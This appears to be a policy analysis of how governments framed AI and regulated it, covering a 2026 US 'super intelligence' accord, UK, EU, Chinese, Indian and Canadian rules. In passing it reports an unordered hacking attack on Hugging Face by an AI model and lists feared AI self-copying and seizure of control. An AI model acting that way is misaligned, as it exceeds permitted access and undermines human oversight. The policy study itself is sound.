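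Congress did little, although Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, wanted immediate action to slow AI down, and Steve Bannon, a prominent Trump ally, spoke in favor of restrictions at the same event as Sanders. WQCS's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) reported that most members were about to leave Washington until after the November election. Republicans were divided, and Democrats, who expected to control at least one chamber in January, seemed ready to wait.

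### "Super Intelligence" and the Accord

Eight days after the hoax posts, Trump told the UN General Assembly that whoever won "super intelligence" would win. On 29 September he ordered federal agencies to use that phrase instead of "artificial intelligence" where the law allows, and to propose a federal definition within 60 days. The law firm Arnold & Porter noted in a November analysis that the order did not change the existing legal definition.

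The president, who had called fear of superintelligence a hoax, thus applied the word to all AI, including spam filters. The change is good evidence that the words people use for AI are a poor guide to what they believe about it. It could also confuse lawmaking, since in the government's new language a bill to ban "superintelligence" would sound like a bill to ban all AI. Sinha argues that such terms distort regulation. The older term has a similar history. John McCarthy chose "artificial intelligence" in 1955 largely to set a research project apart from cybernetics.

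On the same day, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, with Greg Brockman for OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company monitors its models during training and use, and makes sure they don't hack into systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again, and an independent committee of the company's board oversees the results.

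The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". It sets no common testing method and gives the government no auditor of its own (Business Standard's *US AI accord*). Representatives of Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign (Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*). Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility (Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026)). Johnson promised "steady hands" and no legislation (Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026)).

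Two months later, on 3 December, the White House said that the six companies had agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for the internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors will start work a month before there are agreed standards to audit against.

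Several influences are visible in the one-page accord. The clause on hacking follows the break-in at Hugging Face and similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta. Outside evaluators were the first part of Amodei's plan, although the signatories did not promise them the permanent access he had proposed. Nothing in the accord slows development. It is voluntary, as Sacks and Johnson had recommended two weeks earlier, so in this case the view came before the matching policy. Five weeks before the midterm elections, the companies got terms they could accept, and Trump got a response to an issue that the Associated Press had described as a political liability. Any of these influences would have favoured a voluntary deal, and the record doesn't show which mattered most.

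### Data centres and campaign money

Voters influenced one part of AI policy more directly. On 3 November, 41 local measures on data centres were on ballots in ten states, by CNBC's count. Political Wire reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (November 2026) that voters sided against the data centres in nearly all of them. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. The measures restrict construction, which makes them some of the few binding limits on AI that Americans adopted that autumn.

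Local votes against data centres have little to do with any view of what AI will become. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (November 2026) reports that opponents objected to utility bills, water use and air pollution. Annenberg's repeated interviews support this, since opposition to local data centres rose while opinion of AI hardly changed. Conner suggests that people are expressing a general distrust of AI as anger at data centres. That distrust may have made some people more willing to vote no, but people who like AI can also object to higher electricity bills.

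Some voters may oppose a data center because they fear AI will cause human extinction, and others because they dislike the noise of its cooling fans. Whatever their reasons, a lack of sites would slow AI a little. Trump combined the two causes when he described one conspiracy against "AI and Data Centers". This helps him if voters think the fears about AI are silly, but hurts him if their main concern is electricity bills.

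Campaign donors are funding both sides of the debate over AI regulation. Leading the Future, the industry's political committee, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from donors including Andreessen Horowitz. It supports a single set of light national rules in place of state laws. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

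The timing makes it hard to attribute AI policy to donations. House Republicans passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws in May 2025, three months before the political committee Leading the Future existed. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July. Trump's December order against state laws came after the committee's launch, but it pursued an aim his party already had. The donations probably reward politicians who agree with the industry and frighten some who don't, which could stop bills from reaching a vote without leaving a record. Daniel Cochrane of the Institute for Family Studies told NPR that Congress had "fiddled under the influence of big tech lobbyists" while Republican-led states such as Texas, Florida and Utah passed laws. Lobbying may well explain part of that delay, but a party split over who should regulate AI would have been slow without it too.

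### Why an administration that mocks the warnings restricted models

Trump called AI takeover a hoax and, in the same posts, took credit for stopping Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. These positions are compatible if officials fear what people might do with AI but not AI itself.

The June letter fits this explanation closely, because Lutnick restricted the models by the nationality of the user. That makes sense if the danger is foreign spies using the models for hacking, but it does nothing about loss of control, which could also happen with American users. The Action Plan had already included tests for security risks, so officials who acted on Mythos did not have to change their minds about the risk of extinction. IST's national security practitioners likewise worried most about misuse by adversaries.

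If this is right, the government should react more strongly to a model that could help an enemy hack than to one that hacks by itself. That is roughly what happened. A reported jailbreak with no known victim led to a ban within days. The attack on Hugging Face, which nobody had ordered, led two months later to a voluntary accord. The difference may have other causes. OpenAI had already paused training of its largest new model and locked away the model responsible for the attack, while Fable 5 was on sale to the public. Two incidents are also too few to establish a pattern. Still, this is the strongest sign in the American record that a view of AI affects which dangers a government acts on.

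Another explanation is that the administration was punishing Anthropic. The Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk in March, a label it usually reserves for foreign adversaries, and the two were already in court. Dislike may have made officials act sooner and doubt the company's assurances more. But they also held back OpenAI's model two weeks later, though OpenAI had no comparable quarrel with the administration, so dislike can't be the only reason. The government also had an interest as a customer, because early access gives its agencies a powerful tool before others have it. In May the Pentagon had announced agreements to run eight companies' systems on its classified networks (White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026)).

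Rivalry with China explains less about US AI policy than how often it comes up in speeches suggests. It can be used to argue for either releasing a model or withholding it, so it doesn't predict which the government will do. Johnson and Trump cited China as the reason not to slow AI down, while officials defended restrictions on models on national security grounds. RANE's analysts thought those restrictions could help Chinese companies win by slowing American ones.

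The administration's view of AI may have affected policy most by leaving officials unprepared. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, told Politico that because officials had dismissed the risks, they had done no preparation and hired none of the necessary experts. PYMNTS quoted him calling the resulting approval process an "almost vibes-based system." Khan has an obvious interest in the comparison with his former colleagues, and the Commerce Department did have an agreement with Anthropic to test models before release. But Trump's June order had given agencies 60 days to design a process for judging dangerous models, and Lutnick sent his letter on the tenth day.

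## How have other governments framed AI?

The United States is only one country, so its record is a limited test of whether frames shape policy. Governments have often described AI in nearly the same terms at about the same time, so researchers can check whether their laws were also similar.

### Four strategies with the same story

In *Talking AI into Being*, Bareis and Katzenbach (2021) studied 14 AI strategy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany, most published from 2017 to 2020. They read each one closely, grouped the recurring themes, and worked out how those themes formed an argument.

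All four countries argued that AI is an unstoppable revolution, that rivals are already competing for it, and that the outcome is uncertain, so national leaders must act. Germany's high-tech strategy warned that "the fast beat the slow", and China's 2017 plan called AI "a new focus of international competition". Bareis and Katzenbach point out that the argument is inconsistent, because leaders can't do much to shape something unstoppable. The countries wanted AI for different purposes.

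| Country | Main purpose of AI in its strategy | Example |
|---|---|---|
| China | Social order and better living standards | Systems that detect changes in a group's psychology and help keep society stable |
| United States | Strong industry and free markets | Removing barriers that hold back American companies |
| France | Human progress | Early detection of disease, and a warning from President Emmanuel Macron about technology as a means of control |
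| Germany | Manufacturing within ethical limits | "AI made in Germany" |

Bareis and Katzenbach argue that such strategies help to create the futures they describe, because governments fund them and leaders who have made bold promises feel pressure to deliver. This is plausible for research budgets, but the study analysed the text of the strategies and did not trace their effect on later laws. Katzenbach said in an interview with HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, that the strategies' effect on policy was "hard to evaluate for now".

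These strategies may also share an argument because any minister who publishes one has to explain why AI matters and why the government should act. And a few documents can't represent a whole country. For *Negotiating AI(s) futures*, Richter, Katzenbach and Zeng interviewed people from industry, government, universities, the media and civil society in the United States, China and Germany, and found that views of AI varied a good deal within each country.

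### Britain's safety institute

In November 2023 Rishi Sunak's Conservative government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain also set up an AI Safety Institute to test such models. It passed no law about them and left existing regulators to deal with AI in their own fields.

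Later summits moved away from this frame. In Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks, but France called its February 2025 meeting in Paris the AI Action Summit, and India called the 2026 meeting the AI Impact Summit. The EU signed the Paris summit's final statement, but the United States and Britain did not, ORF Middle East noted. The British government complained that the text lacked "practical clarity", according to Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'*.

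On 14 February, days after the summit, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the institute would study dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The same day, the government announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore uses of AI in public services.

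Computing took the change to mean that Britain, like the United States, would pursue innovation without much regulation. It also wrongly concluded that the institute would stop working on the risks of AI. Ten days after the renaming, Kyle told Parliament that dangers might come not only from people who misuse AI but "from the models themselves" (Parallel Parliament, 2025). He also said that the institute's work wouldn't change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had concentrated on security from the start. The institute's public mission no longer included present harms, but it still included loss of control. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* makes a more accurate criticism, that the British institute's new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory turned its attention towards military uses of AI systems with serious security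 flaws.

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026. That month the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) announced a taskforce that would put AI "at the very centre of government", but the *Financial Times*, quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, said the subject had seemed "largely peripheral" to him when he took office. By 12 October his government was explicitly discussing the risk of losing control of AI. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) said ministers would explore covering this risk in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament and which MPs briefed by ControlAI had tried to amend for a similar purpose in March. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, complained in ITPro's *UK's AI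 minister promises greater safeguards* that the plan contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers.

In the second half of November, a Commons committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which identified ten gaps in British safeguards. The committee wanted an AI safety law and a new regulator with power to pause risky training or block a release, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. In the same period, a cyberattack forced the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits, to take some services offline. Then the AI Security Institute wrote to Burnham that companies were using AI to build their next models, and that nobody knew how far this would go.

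Burnham read parts of the letter to a committee of senior MPs on 30 November. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* states his principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". He promised to chair a cabinet committee on AI and to seek a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's 2027 G20 presidency. The compact's four guardrails would cover human control, openness about risks, independent checks, and keeping AI away from people who would misuse it.

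Byrne (2026), in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, writes that the prime minister picked up many of the principles in the committee's report. Liam Byrne chairs that committee, so he has some interest in saying so, and the cyberattack and the letter would probably have been enough without the report. But the fears of 2023 still had an effect. They produced no law that year, but they led to the creation of the institution that sent the letter, whose staff had the job of warning the prime minister. That institution has survived a change of governing party and a change of name, and its budget is about eight times that of its American counterpart, according to Associated Press figures in WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*.

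Their powers are still weak. The institute can test a model only if its developer, and sometimes a foreign government, allows it. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that the United States had blocked foreign testers' access to models. By October, the institute had regained early access to major American models, according to ITPro.

### The EU's product rules

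The EU's AI Act, which member states adopted in May 2024, describes AI as "a tool for people". *Searching for Harmonised Rules* (Ruschemeier and Bareis, 2024) calls the Act the first legally binding regulation of AI across all sectors.

The EU's strongest legal power over companies is to set common rules for what they sell in its single market. Under its rules for toys, lifts and medical devices, manufacturers check a product against legal requirements, usually by following technical standards, before they put it on sale. The AI Act applies this method to AI systems, and sorts them by what people use them for:

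- It bans a few uses, such as scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment.
- It allows high-risk uses, such as choosing job applicants or deciding who gets public benefits, if the provider manages the risks, checks the data, keeps records and makes human oversight possible.
- It requires openness about some other uses. A chatbot's users, for instance, must know that they are talking to a machine.
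- It leaves most remaining uses alone.

Under the Act, an AI agent that decides housing benefit claims is high-risk. Software that only sorts the incoming forms may avoid the heavier duties because the Act makes an exception for narrow procedural tasks. This exception partly addresses Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint about rules that label whole fields as high-risk.

People who wrote to the European Commission about the draft AI Act disagreed about what AI is, according to Bakiner's 2023 analysis of 302 responses, which Oldenburg and Papyshev summarise. They also disagreed about AI's relationship to society, how far law can or should steer technology, and how far lawmakers should intervene in scientific disputes. Different types of organisation described the problems differently, and many disagreed with the lawmakers about how AI's characteristics should affect the rules. So the AI Act does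 not express a single European view of AI. However, respondents chose to take part, and the range of their opinions can't show who influenced the law. Finding that out would require comparing each group's requests with the changes between the draft and the final text.

### Rules for the most capable models

The EU's AI Act sorts systems by their use, which leaves no obvious place for a model that can be used for many purposes. The Commission's 2021 draft had no rules for such models. After ChatGPT appeared, the European Parliament added some, but in November 2023 France, Germany and Italy objected and proposed codes of conduct instead. Euractiv reported that month that the Commission was trying to keep rules for these models by proposing a tiered approach, and negotiators agreed on one in December.

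Every developer of a general-purpose model now has to document it and have a copyright policy. If a model poses "systemic risk", the developer must also test it, reduce that risk, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order.

The Bletchley summit took place during the final weeks of these negotiations. Its declaration warned of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and the same words appear in the Act's introductory recitals, which attribute them to international approaches. This is unusually direct evidence that lawmakers adopted a frame from a summit. The summit probably didn't produce the duties themselves, because Parliament had voted for rules on these models five months earlier.

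A voluntary code of practice, published in 2025, explains how developers can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. It lists loss of control over AI among the dangers they should assess. The EU's AI Office consulted about 1,000 organisations and individuals on the code and gave them ten days to comment on the first draft, according to CEPA's *Europe's AI Act Stumbles Out of the Gate*.

*How Brussels reproduces Silicon Valley technosolutionism* (Oleart and Flores Moleón, 2026) compares the EU's AI Act and its code of practice with ethics guidelines that an expert group wrote for the Commission in 2019. The comparison covers eight points, including what future each text presents as desirable, who should be responsible, and whether AI is a problem or a solution. The 2019 guidelines treated ethics as a continuing debate and included questions about AI's effects on the environment. The code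 mostly calls for reports and evaluations, and it lets companies define how much systemic risk is acceptable. Oleart and Flores Moleón conclude that Big Tech now helps write the rules that bind it.

The critics have a point about the code. Their complaint that the Act never names the large companies is weaker, since laws normally assign duties to roles such as "provider". Many technology companies lobbied against duties that the Act imposes anyway, although their industry spends more on lobbying in Brussels than any other.

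### Why the EU postponed its high-risk rules

Most of the EU's duties for high-risk AI were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amendment came into force six days earlier and postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

The Commission's official reason was that the technical standards were late. This problem follows from treating AI as a product. When companies prove that they comply by following standards, unfinished standards leave them with duties but no settled way to show that they have met them. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Simplifying European AI Regulation*, a study of how to revise the Act, discussed the timetable for standards and a postponement, and described the argument over the EU's digital laws as highly political.

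The Commission had also changed the way it talked about AI. At the Paris summit, its president, Ursula von der Leyen, promised to cut red tape and announced a plan to raise €200 billion for AI. Its *AI Continent Action Plan* of April 2025 described a race in which Europe risked falling behind the United States and China. That July, the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause on the AI Act.

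Late standards are probably the better explanation for a postponement, because they would justify some delay under any framing of AI. But the Commission could have kept the date and temporarily accepted less formal proof of compliance. Its choice to delay instead fits the new emphasis on competition. Because of the delay, people who apply for jobs or benefits will wait at least sixteen months longer for the protections.

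### China's two kinds of control

China's 2017 AI plan set a goal for the country to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. It presented AI as a means of competing, protecting national security and "effectively maintaining social stability".

China's first binding AI rules mostly covered what people see online. In 2022 and 2023 the government regulated recommendation algorithms, synthetic images and voices, and then generative AI. Companies that offer chatbots to the public have to make sure the output upholds "core socialist values". If a service could influence public opinion, its provider also has to register the algorithm and undergo a security assessment.

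China softened some of its generative AI rules because it wanted growth. The April 2023 draft would have required companies to guarantee that their training data was accurate. The final version, published three months later, only required them to take steps to improve accuracy. It also exempted systems that companies develop but do not offer to the public, though MIRI's researchers would most want rules at that stage.

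Chinese officials have also warned about losing control of AI itself. China signed the Bletchley Declaration, and in September 2024 a national cybersecurity standards committee published a safety framework whose list of future dangers included AI that acquires resources by itself, copies itself and tries to seize control from people. Two months later Xi Jinping agreed with Biden that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

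These statements bear on whether China would ever agree to a halt, because they show that its officials know the case for one and think it respectable enough to publish. They are weaker evidence that those officials believe it. The 2024 framework is not binding, and the committee published it in English as well as Chinese, so it was partly meant for foreigners. China's enforceable rules of 2022 and 2023 do much more to protect the state's control over information than to protect human control over AI.

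### India and Canada

India's government published AI governance guidelines in November 2025, three months before it hosted the Delhi summit. One of their principles is "Innovation over Restraint". In keeping with that principle, the guidelines concluded that India didn't need a separate AI law for the time being because existing laws covered most of the risks.

A Canadian bill introduced in 2022 would have put duties on companies responsible for "high-impact" AI systems, a category much like the EU's high-risk one. The bill died in January 2025, when Justin Trudeau, who was about to resign as prime minister, ended the session of Parliament, which killed every unfinished government bill. A few months later the new AI minister, Evan Solomon, said that Canada would stop "over-indexing on warnings and regulation", but his preference for growth did not cause the bill's failure.

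### Frames, legal habits and companies

The governments that Bareis and Katzenbach studied all presented AI as an inevitable race, but their laws differed widely. China restricted what chatbots can say, France and Germany came under the EU's AI Act, and the United States passed no comparable federal law. Warnings about loss of control also led to different policies. Britain, China and the EU all signed the Bletchley Declaration, which included such a warning, but by the end of 2024 only the EU had responded with binding duties for developers of the largest models.

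Different frames can also produce similar rules. The EU and China both require labels on some AI-generated material. European lawmakers justify the labels mainly by the public's need to trust what it sees, while Chinese regulators do so partly on national security grounds.

Legal tradition explains the form of these policies better than how leaders framed AI. The EU regulates products, so it wrote a product law, and it would probably have done so even if its leaders had talked mostly about extinction. China already supervised online publishing and extended that supervision to algorithms and chatbots. British ministers can create and fund a testing institute without a new law, as Sunak did.

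Industrial interest seems to explain the strictness of AI rules better than framing does. In 2018 Macron presented AI as a moral responsibility and warned of an Orwellian future. In 2023, while he was still president, France opposed binding rules for general-purpose models, and he warned that Europe would end up regulating things it no longer produced or invented. The main change in between was that France now had a company worth protecting, Mistral, founded in April 2023. Germany, which also objected, had Aleph Alpha. Even if France's strategy had always combined ethics with competition and Macron only changed the emphasis, the founding of Mistral would have been a better clue than his framing to which would take priority.
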